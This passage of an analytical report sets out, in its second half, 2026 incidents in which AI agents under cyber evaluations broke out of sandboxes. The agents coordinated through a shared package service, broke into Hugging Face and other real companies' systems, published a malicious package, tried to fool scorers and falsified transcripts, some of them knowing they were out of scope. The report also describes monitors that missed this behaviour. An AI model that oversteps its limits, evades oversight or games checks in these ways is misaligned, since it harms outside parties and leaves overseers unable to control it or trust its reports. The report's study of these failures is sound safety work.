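| Insect control | Insecticide on rabbits and burrows, treatment of swamps against mosquitoes, baited fly traps | Fewer insects |
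| Carcass removal | Few rabbits infected at once, each carcass removed within a day | Less virus to pick up |
| Staff hygiene | Disinfectant footbaths, changes of clothes and shoes | None |
| Outer fence | Electrified barrier against rabbits and cats around about 50 hectares | None |
| Rabbit-free zone | A strip 300 metres wide around the quarantine area | A short flight |
| Sea | About 4 km of water | A longer flight |

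Staff also kept uninfected rabbits in some of the sites as sentinels to reveal any spread, and monitored the rabbits elsewhere on the island. The South Australian government had agreed on a plan, Operation Garter, to kill rabbits on the nearby mainland if the virus got there.

Most of these barriers blocked the same pathway, the movement of infected rabbits. Suppose that each of three fences let through one infected rabbit in a hundred, independently of the others. Only one rabbit in a million would get past all three. Flies could pass over every fence, however, so adding more fences would not reduce the chance of escape by fly. The only real protection against insects was to reduce their numbers and their contact with carcasses, and both measures depended on conditions that changed with the weather.

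### How the virus got out

The first experiments began in March 1995. In each, the scientists put ten rabbits in a site, infected two and watched the other eight for three weeks. Sometimes the virus spread to none of the eight, and once it quickly killed seven of them. Over the whole trial, 14 deliberately infected rabbits led to only 13 further infections, fewer than one each, which is too few to keep an outbreak going.

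The containment measures had reduced the spread seen in the trial. Staff were removing carcasses and killing insects, so the trial mostly measured how the virus spread by contact between rabbits. That was useful to know, but it was a poor guide to how the virus would spread outside the fences, where carcasses lay in the open and nobody was killing insects.

On 1 July the virus appeared in a sentinel site. The team thought a scavenging raven might have carried it there. They killed the rabbits in all three affected sites and tightened their precautions against scavengers. The virus stayed contained during an experiment in mid-August. The raven may well have been to blame for the July spread, since flies are less abundant in midwinter, although some blowflies remain active. Either way, the success in August was weak evidence that the barriers would hold in spring, when flies are more abundant.

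The next experiment began on 13 September. Warm weather from 18 to 20 September brought out more insects, and on 22 September the team found infected rabbits in sentinel sites. A week later it found a dead one outside the quarantine area. Staff poisoned rabbits and ripped up burrows there, but cases continued on the island until 19 October.

The virus had already spread further than anyone knew. *Rabbit haemorrhagic disease* (Schwensow, Cooke and colleagues, 2014) gives arrival dates that South Australian officials estimated from how decayed the carcasses were and how far the disease had spread around them. The table compares these with the dates when people first found dead rabbits. The last two distances are from Point Pearce.

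| Place | Estimated arrival | First dead rabbit found | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wardang Island, outside quarantine | 24 September | 29 September | – |
| Point Pearce, on the mainland | 1 October | 12 October | 5 km from quarantine area |
| Yunta | 12–22 October | 25–28 October | 360 km |
| Near Blinman | 12–22 October | 25–28 October | 390 km |

By the time Operation Garter began at Point Pearce, the virus had probably been there for 11 days and may have been reaching inland areas. Killing every rabbit at Point Pearce would not have helped. In early November a national committee on animal diseases decided that the virus was established in Australia, and officials gave up trying to stop it.

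The virus reached Queensland by December and central Victoria by March 1996. John Kovaliski, who collated reports from across the country, found that it moved more than 50 km a week in spring and autumn and more slowly in summer. Rabbits could not have carried it that fast. Their home ranges are rarely more than 600 metres across, and an infected rabbit takes about two days to become infectious, so a virus spreading from rabbit to rabbit would cover roughly 2 km a week.

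Schwensow and colleagues report that rabbit numbers fell by 60 per cent nationally. The first outbreak killed over 90 per cent of rabbits in the dry Flinders Ranges, while numbers changed little in some wetter districts.

### The evidence for flies

The best evidence comes from the island, where traps just outside the quarantine area caught blowflies on 24 September, five days before anyone found a dead rabbit there. Later tests found the virus in one blowfly species, according to Meat & Livestock Australia's *Analysis of the Spread of Rabbit Calicivirus from Wardang Island* (1996), a summary of CSIRO's investigation. A second blowfly species and the bushflies from the same catch tested negative.

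Laboratory work then showed how flies could pass the virus on. Researchers fed blowflies on the livers of dead rabbits and detected the virus in the flies for up to nine days. The flies' fresh droppings contained enough virus to infect a rabbit that ate them. Schwensow and colleagues describe the virus as viable for all nine days, but the test used on the flies detects genetic material and can't distinguish live virus from dead. The droppings that infected rabbits came from flies that had fed recently.

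The main evidence for the virus's long journey inland is a reconstruction of the winds. Wardhaugh and Rochester calculated where insects leaving the island between 12 and 14 October would have gone, and their projections matched the places where the disease later appeared. Genetic evidence also suggests that the virus jumped directly from the island to Yunta, because virus from the two places was identical, whereas virus from Point Pearce differed slightly.

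Cooke and Fenner call the case for insects strong but circumstantial, which seems fair. But the wind reconstruction has a gap, because winds in mid-October can't explain the first sea crossing if the virus reached Point Pearce on about 1 October. Schwensow and colleagues note that nobody has measured how far these blowflies travel in a day or a week. *The impact of integrating rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus (K5) release* describes a later field trial in which researchers detected another strain in flies at least 1.6 km from where they had released it, and possibly 14.5 km away, though other releases nearby might account for the more distant detection. A distance of 14.5 km would be enough to reach the mainland but falls far short of Yunta.

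The investigators thought birds were unlikely carriers and ruled out accidental spread by staff, though the published summaries do not explain how they could be sure. In March 1996 the programme's coordinator, Nicholas Newland, still had no formal position on how the virus had escaped, but doubted that anyone had smuggled it off the island, as Adler (1996) reported in *Hippity hop goes the virus*.

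People helped spread the virus on the mainland. Some farmers moved carcasses, and others introduced the virus to new districts before the government allowed it. The virus at Yunta would also have matched if someone had driven a dead rabbit there. Yunta and Blinman were in areas with many rabbits, where a farmer might have wanted the disease. But people carrying the virus doesn't easily explain its sudden appearance in uninhabited country, or on Spilsby Island, which has no residents and lies 20 km offshore.

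O'Brien and Thomas (1998), in *Rabbit calicivirus*, concluded that insects were the most likely cause of the escape but that nobody had established it conclusively. There is good evidence that flies carried the virus out of the pens, and they probably took it across the water. Their role in its spread inland is less certain, because the case for it depends on a wind model and on the lack of a better explanation.

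### What the planners knew about insects

The insect pathway was less of a surprise than Bravo's huge cloud. German researchers had published experiments on transmission by flies in 1991, and in 1994 the Australian laboratory testing the virus reported that mosquitoes and rabbit fleas could transmit it. The planners knew enough to use insecticide and set traps.

They apparently judged that reducing the number of insects would be enough. Some evidence supported this. Researchers who followed an outbreak in a Spanish national park had concluded in 1994 that insects were not important there, and in south-eastern Spain the disease had advanced only about 15 km a month.

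A rabbit virus had already spread far beyond a trial site in Australia. Early field releases of myxoma virus failed in dry country without mosquitoes, according to the review *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses*. Scientists then tried wetter areas, where insects could carry the virus, and from December 1950 it spread from one or more trial sites across much of south-eastern Australia.

David Matson, an American physician who studied related viruses, told Adler that the programme "clearly had failed planning" and that the spread was avoidable. His criticism seems too harsh on the precautions as a whole, but fair on the decision to continue into spring, because the team had a warning in July and nothing in the pens could stop a fly that had already fed on a carcass.

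Containment was difficult because the scientists wanted to learn how the virus behaved in different seasons, which gave them a reason to test it when flies were abundant. They also needed natural warrens in the open air. O'Brien and Thomas cite the escape as a sign of how difficult biosecurity is under realistic field conditions.

### From escape to official release

CSIRO had expected to release the virus in 1998 if the trials went well. After the escape, Australia would have the disease whatever the government decided, and the only choice left was whether to help it spread. The government still invited public comment and received 472 submissions, of which 78 per cent supported release and 9 per cent opposed it.

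Australian and New Zealand ministers unanimously approved the virus in September 1996, and official releases began on 9 October. Within two years there had been more than 700 releases, many in places the virus had already reached. Observers saw no obvious sign of the disease at about a quarter of the release sites.

The escape virtually stopped the trade in wild rabbit meat, which had supported the equivalent of about 140 full-time shooters and meat workers. Most farmers and conservationists welcomed the result, and native shrubs began to recover in parts of the Flinders Ranges. But the trial's boundary had failed completely, and the outcome was tolerable mainly because the virus attacked a pest that the government already wanted to kill.

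### The argument over host range and trust

The outcome would have been far worse if the virus had infected other animals. Alvin Smith, an American veterinary scientist, warned that related viruses had crossed between species, including one that infected seals, pigs and people. CSIRO replied that it had injected 28 species with enough virus to kill a thousand rabbits, and that the virus had not survived in any of them. Smith called the work a good start but told da Silva that it "proves nothing about whether this virus can spill over into another species".

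Smith was right that tests on a few dozen species can't rule out infection in untested species, or in the tested ones after the virus mutates. But the critics had no example of this virus causing disease in anything except rabbits. The Australian and New Zealand tests eventually covered 33 other species and found no infection, although kiwis given very large doses produced some antibodies. A government study of people exposed to the virus found no antibodies or additional illness. Almost two decades after the escape, Schwensow and colleagues still described the disease as specific to European rabbits.

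CSIRO handled the dispute less well than it handled the tests. A German virologist, Heinz-Jürgen Thiel, urged the agency to publish its data so that others could judge the risk, and another scientist accused it of "damage control". Even if the agency was right about the virus, it was asking people to trust its safety tests just after its quarantine had failed.

Trust mattered even more in New Zealand, which had helped to fund the research. On 2 July 1997 its agriculture ministry refused to allow the virus in. Less than eight weeks later, officials confirmed the virus on a farm in Central Otago, where someone had introduced it illegally. Farmers were soon spreading it on purpose, which the government legalised in September.

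The Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment's *The Rabbit Calicivirus Disease (RCD) Saga* (1998) treats the episode as a failure of a whole system, in which farmers paid the full cost of rabbit control while years of official research led them to expect a biological remedy. The government had tried to explain the risks and benefits to the public, but many opponents distrusted it, and the information may have helped landowners decide to break the law. The sea between Australia and New Zealand is much wider than the water around Wardang Island, but it could not keep the virus out because people in New Zealand wanted to bring it in.

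## OpenAI's evaluation and the intrusion into Hugging Face, 2026

OpenAI had warnings before its evaluation went wrong. Some of its staff saw AI agents getting around their restrictions in late May 2026, about six weeks before agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, the platform for AI models and datasets. The scientists on Wardang Island also had a warning when the rabbit virus turned up in the wrong pen in July 1995. They kept testing, and the virus escaped that September.

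Most public information about the incident comes from OpenAI, mainly from a technical report it published on 26 August. Hugging Face has given its own account, and three outside researchers have examined the agents' messages and reasoning.

### The test and its boundary

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks, each built around a real flaw in widely used software, such as the Linux operating system or part of the Chrome browser (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, *ExploitGym*, 2026). The agent receives the software and an input that triggers the flaw. It must turn the flaw into a working attack on a test copy and prove the attack worked by retrieving a hidden flag. In the original version, another AI model reads the record of the run and rejects the result if the agent took a shortcut, such as using an easier flaw.

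The tasks are hard. In the first published results, in May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did best, solving 157 of the 898 tasks with two hours allowed for each. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120.

Two newer OpenAI models took part in the July incident. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. The other was a research model of similar scale that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI had switched off its product filters, as it usually does in its cyber evaluations.

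Each agent worked in its own sandbox without direct internet access, and OpenAI intended the agents to have no contact with one another. But they all shared one internal service, a copy of Artifactory, which fetched software packages from the internet for them.

The service was connected to both the agents and the internet, which left a pathway through the boundary. It also gave the agents a shared space where one could find what another had left. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI called the environment "highly isolated". But Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said that an environment with such a connection was not truly sealed off, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). Khlaaf used to audit systems like those in nuclear power plants, which operators often keep physically disconnected from the internet.

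OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox. But such tests mostly check for weaknesses that someone has thought of, and the agents got out through flaws in the package service that the service's developer didn't know about.

### Six weeks of warnings

The table gives the main events from OpenAI's technical report, with times in UTC where the hour matters.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What the companies did |
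|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Left each other messages in the package service during training | – |
| 26 May | Used a flaw in the service to reach the internet | A team at OpenAI noticed messages and forbidden internet access around this time |
| 26 June | Took administrator control of the service during an ExploitGym run | – |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network | An alert went off; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
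| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI discovered the takeover and took the service offline |
| 6–7 July | – | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed evaluations |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Reached the internet again | – |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion |
| 16 July | – | Hugging Face disclosed it, without knowing the source |
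| 19 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's research network | A new alert led OpenAI to stop the runs |
| 20 July | – | OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion |

The trouble started in training, when OpenAI accidentally gave agents tasks they could not complete. On 8 May, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on the internet, but it had no internet access. It tried to get online through the package service and failed, but left a file there. Four days later, an agent in another training run was also missing a file, and left a note on the service asking other agents to upload it. More agents found these notes and added their own, using the service as a message board.

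On 26 May, agents had also used other people's Hugging Face accounts to create files on the platform, during what OpenAI describes as unrelated research. OpenAI has found no connection to the later intrusion. But the boundary had already failed in May, because agents under test were acting on an outside company's platform without permission.

In late May, a team noticed the messages and the internet access, which were the two main parts of the problem. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or realise how much the agents' communication mattered.

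The alert on 27 June was probably the best chance to prevent the intrusion. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and correctly concluded that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and move through the network. On-call staff still advised letting the run continue. OpenAI's technical report gives no reason for this advice.

Stopping that run would not by itself have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents that carried it out started on 7 July or later. But stopping it would probably have led people to ask why agents in separate sandboxes were talking to each other, and somebody would have needed an answer before starting the next run.

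OpenAI treated the outage of 4 July mainly as a software security problem. It closed the flaw that had given agents administrator control, reported it to the developer and rebuilt the service, which also erased the messages. Evaluations restarted on 7 July, and shortly after midnight agents were on the internet again. On 9 July they found another way out through a different flaw in the same service. OpenAI had closed the known routes, but the agents still had the same impossible tasks and the same reason to look for a new route.

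Deleting the messages did not remove what the models had learned. OpenAI notes that it trained the research model while the message board existed and agents could reach the internet through the service. By the evening of 8 July, agents had built a new board.

### The intrusion and its discovery

The agents first ran their own commands on a Hugging Face server on the afternoon of 11 July, and in less than 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several parts of the company's infrastructure. Over the whole intrusion they ran code on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained passwords and keys for other internal systems. They also took over a test application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used accounts on other services.

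The lasting damage seems to have been limited. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets that users download. It still had to rebuild the affected servers, replace credentials, hire outside investigators and advise users to change their access keys.

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement and told the public on 16 July. The pattern of more than 17,000 recorded events showed that AI agents were responsible, but Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's data was safe.

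OpenAI's second security alert came at 12:03 on 19 July, more than 11 days after agents had regained access to the internet. It concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own network, and nobody yet saw a link to Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. Hugging Face's investigation helped OpenAI connect the intrusion to its test, because Hugging Face recognised the credentials as ones the intruder had taken.

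OpenAI disclosed its involvement the next day, though the law may not have required it to. Booth reports that new laws in California and New York require large AI companies to disclose a safety incident only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, the Alabama attorney general's office sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and other states asked it to preserve documents.

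### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour partly to tasks that may have had no solution. Of the 898 tasks in the benchmark, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's testing. These made up 22 per cent of the benchmark but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Each was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a task that a model had solved.

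That is strong evidence that unsolved tasks drew agents to the board, though it doesn't show that the tasks' impossibility was the cause. An agent stops working once it solves its task, so the agents still running after many hours would mostly have been those with very hard tasks, possible or not. The practical consequence is similar either way, because a test meant to find the limit of a model's ability has to include tasks beyond it.

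The agents' persistence made this worse. They rarely gave up, and OpenAI had let some of them reason for far longer than its products allow. The longer they worked, the more likely they were to probe the sandbox and find the message board.

OpenAI also traces some of the behaviour to reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model tries tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it and received the reward. Another agent had to change the time shown on a social media post, but its tools could not do this. It broke into the underlying system, changed the time and also received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

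The habit of communicating probably has a similar origin. OpenAI trains models to share work through an official tool, and believes this taught them to look for collaborators even when the tool was off. During the training run OpenAI examined, the more serious kind of unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply, but the overall rate stayed fairly flat and so did not reveal the change.

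OpenAI adds that its usual protections would have helped. In later experiments, the instructions and software it uses in its products made models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. OpenAI also has systems that read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run them on these evaluations. It says the current version of these systems would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

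The claim about monitoring deserves some caution because OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, and they might do less well on behaviour nobody has seen yet. An alert would also have needed a better response than the one on 27 June.

### What outside investigators found

OpenAI invited researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. They sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

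OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small fraction took part in the intrusion. But a failure rate per run would be misleading, because the runs were not independent. When one agent found a way into Hugging Face, hundreds of others could use it within hours.

The investigators also corrected OpenAI's statement of 21 July that the agents broke into Hugging Face to get test solutions. Within hours of setting up the main board, agents had found a way to produce the flags without solving their tasks. They had also read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. Many spent the next days looking for a way to fool it. Of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time, 97 showed an interest in learning about or accessing the scorer, according to an AI classifier that the investigators did not have time to check carefully.

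OpenAI's version of the benchmark had no such check. The agents could have passed by submitting their flags, so the intrusion did not raise their scores.

Many agents knew that they were exceeding their scope. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one reasoned. Another noted that the attack was out of scope, but continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. One agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but dropped the idea when another objected that this would be social engineering. Such concerns rarely changed what agents did. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent took part in it. A search of the transcripts, which record each agent's reasoning and actions, found between three and six agents that considered alerting a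 human, but none of them did so.

The agents also tried to falsify their transcripts. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts the investigators examined contained false entries, all apparently small tests of the method. The agents' stated aim was nearly always to fool the automatic scorer, and they seldom reasoned about deceiving people.

Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of ExploitGym's tasks, or about 270 to 360, are impossible to solve through the intended flaw. That is well above the 198 tasks that OpenAI's models had never answered correctly. Since OpenAI did not check how a model had obtained its flag, some of the answers counted as correct may have come from shortcuts. If so, the benchmark overstated the models' skill at the intended task even before July.

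### The limits of the investigation

The investigators had only six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits. They took no payment, and they thought the transcripts OpenAI gave them covered the vast majority of relevant activity. But OpenAI set the period they could study, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all their data came from 7 July onwards. They could not run the research model themselves because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

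They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response or how the behaviour arose in training. Their work therefore supports OpenAI's account of what the agents did and why, but not its account of the missed warnings or the rewards in training. OpenAI had little reason to invent facts that embarrass it, though it could have left out other facts.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note otherwise, none of the removals mattered to their conclusions. They also admit that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their findings.

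The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of them. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models in the attack and accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents. The investigators found that it made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The counts of agents and messages are probably sound, because the investigators could trace messages back to the transcripts. Findings about motive and deception are less certain because they depend more on GPT-5.6 Sol's interpretation.

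### A rare coincidence or a loss of control

OpenAI's technical report describes the incident as an outlier, caused by "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that misled other agents. This description has some support. OpenAI says it has found no other case as serious, most agents never used the board, and the models lacked the protections they have in products.

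But the separate events were not rare. Impossible tasks had appeared in training in May. Agents built message boards both before and after OpenAI rebuilt the package service, and they reached the internet through that service in May, June and July. On 19 July, agents based on a different internal model took over the service again, using material left by earlier agents. An OpenAI employee told Booth anonymously that related incidents "have been happening for a while" inside the company.

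These conditions were connected. According to OpenAI, hard tasks kept agents working longer, which made them more likely to find the board. Training had also made the research model persistent and inclined to collaborate. With tens of thousands of such agents, a shared service and no monitoring of their reasoning, some outcome of this kind seems fairly likely, even if nobody could have predicted that the target would be Hugging Face.

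Outside researchers saw the incident as a warning about loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' wishes and the operators cannot reliably restrain them. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, asked what to expect from much more powerful models if this one could not be contained. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network thought that even the best containment practices might not be good enough. Both spoke to Booth in July, a month before the detailed reports appeared. OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot" and said that its models' abilities now make loss of control possible.

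Much of the later evidence supports them. The agents pursued a goal nobody had given them, knew they were out of scope and continued for days without their operators' knowledge. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which is hard to explain as mere determination to pass a test.

However, the record shows that OpenAI could have ended the run on 27 June and that its staff decided not to. The agents were pursuing a better score, often got in each other's way and mostly ignored the people who might have shut them down. The incident was therefore partly a failure of judgement by people who still had control, and Khlaaf's criticism of the sandbox suggests that OpenAI had not exhausted ordinary security measures.

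By the time OpenAI began stopping the runs on 19 July, agents had read 956 secrets stored in its systems, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert that day. Wijk and colleagues could not examine what the agents did with this access, because the period OpenAI had set for them ended six days earlier.

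## Tests of AI models with an open internet connection, 2026

OpenAI's agents had to exploit unknown software flaws before they could reach the internet and break into Hugging Face. In two other sets of tests that year, the connection was already open. Irregular, a firm that tests models for several leading AI companies, ran evaluations that had no internet access according to the instructions, but a set-up mistake had left it on. Staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI) turned the internet on deliberately.

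OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led to the discovery of the problem at Irregular. Anthropic began searching its own test records on 23 July, and by 24 July it had found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI about a similar case on 29 July. The earliest intrusion found so far dates from January.

### Why nobody noticed the open connection

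Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) describes Irregular as a start-up that top AI companies trust to evaluate their newest models. The firm usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations before a release. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes the scenario behind several of the intrusions, in which a model had to help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company access sensitive data. Irregular's engineers invented a name for the company and looked for real businesses that used it, but missed a little-known website with the same name.

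The instructions gave the model the target's name and its addresses inside the simulated network. Anthropic blames the open connection on a misunderstanding with Irregular, and says neither company knew the connection was open. Neither has explained exactly what the misunderstanding was. Irregular considers some internet access essential for certain realistic tests, and now plans a clearer process for agreeing on each test's set-up with its customers. That suggests the two companies made different assumptions.

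Irregular says the intrusions happened in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Ordinary security monitoring was little help because a model in these tests is supposed to attack things, so almost everything it does looks suspicious. A rate of 1 in 10,000 isn't low for a firm that works on this scale, since 10,000 runs, if independent, would have about a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one intrusion.

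### What Anthropic's models did

Anthropic has now found four incidents, involving seven runs, in its tests at Irregular. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. The table combines details from Anthropic's July report and *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which it published on 9 September.

| Model | What happened to the task | Effects outside the test | How the run ended |
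|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | The model accidentally cut off its own target | Took control of an outside machine and read one person's personal information | Reached its usage limit |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The model could not find the flag | Broke into the real company with the fictional target's name | Lost access, in the run Anthropic studied most closely |
| Mythos 5 | The model spent most of the run trying to publish a software package | The package ran on 15 real systems | Session timed out |
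| Internal research model | The target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into one company's system | Recognised a real company and stopped |

Opus 4.7 did the most damage, according to Anthropic's July report. In its four runs, the model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In September, Anthropic added that it had also downloaded users' chat histories and deleted an account.

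The harmful package that Mythos 5 published was on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software, for less than an hour before PyPI removed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 affected systems belonged to security companies, which install new packages in isolation to check them for malicious code. One company's system leaked credentials, and the model used them to enter the company's live database, although it had no prior information about the company. The harm depended on who happened to install the package while it was available, which nobody could have predicted by examining the test's network.

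There was plenty of time to intervene, since Mythos 5 reached the real internet at about step 30 of nearly 1,900 and did not publish the package until about step 1,400. Anthropic acknowledges that watching the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

The Opus 4.6 run was different because the model tried to stop. Once it found that it had made its task impossible, it used a command to abandon the exercise, but a fault in Anthropic's test software prevented this. The model tried to give up seven more times, and between attempts it broke into someone else's machine. A working exit might have prevented the whole incident. Anthropic later tested this on the internal research model by replaying that model's run with an offer to end the task without penalty. The model accepted every time, within four turns of finding that its target had gone.

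### The search for more incidents

In August, while collecting records for METR to review, Anthropic found more runs with internet access that its first search had missed, including the January incident. The July figure of six runs in 141,006 therefore came from an incomplete count.

The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, including records from training and from evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, about 2 per cent. Claude reviewed these, found the four known incidents again and found no others of similar or worse severity.

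That is fairly reassuring, but it depends on a Claude model's judgement of other Claude models. When Anthropic tried one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 run, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the surroundings as simulated. The monitor flagged about half when the reasoning was removed. The large search did find this incident again, so it evidently didn't fail in the same way on that run, but it might have on others.

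The search also does not rule out milder cases. In October Anthropic described further activity by its agents on outside websites. The New York Times reported that the agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department form and that the department did not process them (quoted in Willison, 2026).

### The same tests at OpenAI, Meta and Google

At least one of OpenAI's models also attacked a real website with the same name as a fictional target, then found credentials and used them to operate the site. OpenAI said in August that Irregular had found no effects beyond the site's own data, though its audit was continuing.

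Meta confirmed a similar incident on 5 August. A spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", according to a CNN report quoted in Willison's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Capacity's *Three labs, one containment failure* (2026) identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1. Meta seems to have released far less detail than Anthropic or OpenAI.

Google's Gemini models entered three companies' systems in May, also during a test by Irregular (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). Google learned of this at the end of July but thought it did not have to tell the public, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). It confirmed the intrusions in September, when the Wall Street Journal was about to report them. Its explanation was that the models had caused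 no harm and had stopped each time they detected that a company was real.

The models had already broken in by that point, though stopping was better than carrying on. Google's silence also means any public count of such incidents depends partly on what each company considers worth disclosing.

Irregular says that all these disclosures concern the same underlying issue, which came from a single scenario. That fits the shared-name case, in which models from several companies attacked one real site. Opus 4.7 found user accounts there that Anthropic suspects other AI agents had created. But it doesn't fit Anthropic's account, in which the first three incidents and the January incident each involved a different fictional scenario. The open connection affected more of Irregular's tests than the unlucky choice of name did.

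Four developers had each arranged their own tests, but they all relied on the same supplier, so one mistake could send several developers' models to the same outside company's website. When its July report was published, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations then known to be affected, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a model during a test, and an alignment failure is a model behaving in ways its developer does not want. Anthropic reasoned that because the models' instructions said they were offline, the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were part of the simulation. It was also somewhat reassured that the internal research model, the newest of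 the three then involved, had stopped on its own.

By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had identified two alignment problems in addition to the operational one. The September assessment calls them biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is already doing, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but it concedes that in July it relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

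The change is based mainly on experiments with the Mythos 5 run. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Researchers showed the results of its actions, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79 per cent of them to have come from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled the evidence as real in only three cases, about 1 per cent of its actions. The comparison is slightly unfair to the model, because the fresh copies saw none of the earlier context, and a model told by its testers that it is offline has some reason to discount realistic details.

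In Anthropic's editing experiments, researchers returned to the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, added signs that the internet was real, and let the model continue. The model wrote that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent, but it still acted outside its sandbox in roughly 45 per cent, about as often as before. A false belief that the internet wasn't real therefore can't be the whole explanation for its behaviour.

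Only a flat statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped the model from publishing the package by its original route. Even then, the model searched for a simulated way to publish it in 22 per cent of replays.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but wrongly assumed that it had agreed to take part. Further evidence that the company was real did not change the model's behaviour. When the researchers added a notice that access was not permitted, the share of replays in which the model acted against the site fell from about 69 per cent to 23 per cent, and most of the remaining activity was reading rather than tampering. An explicit prohibition in the user's instructions reduced the share to zero. None of the four original prompts specified which systems were in scope, so the people who wrote the test still seem partly responsible for this failure.

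A written limit may lose its effect over a run, however. The researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped in 90 per cent of replays when this reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent when three of its own turns followed the reminder. A sentence at the start of a run with almost 1,900 steps may therefore have much less effect than its author expects.

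The research model's behaviour has also turned out to be less reassuring than Anthropic first thought. When the researchers replayed its run from the point where it had recognised a real company, it backed off within ten steps in only 5.5 per cent of replays. Anthropic writes that the original outcome may have been lucky. In the other replays, the model might have stopped later, but nobody knows how much further it would have gone.

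### What the testers could have known about the model

Irregular argues that the intrusions show nothing notable about any particular model's capabilities or behaviour, because the real site lacked common security protections and most frontier models could have broken into it. It is probably right about capabilities, but the September experiments suggest it is wrong about behaviour, because Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 responded differently to similar warnings. Two equally skilled models can pose different risks in a test that can reach real systems if one of them stops sooner.

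Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic trained one version of the model on tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure when a legitimate obstacle blocked the way, and another version without these tasks. Employees found the version trained without them much more usable, and tests showed it was only slightly less aligned, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake that probably made the model less aligned, though it has not found a single root cause.

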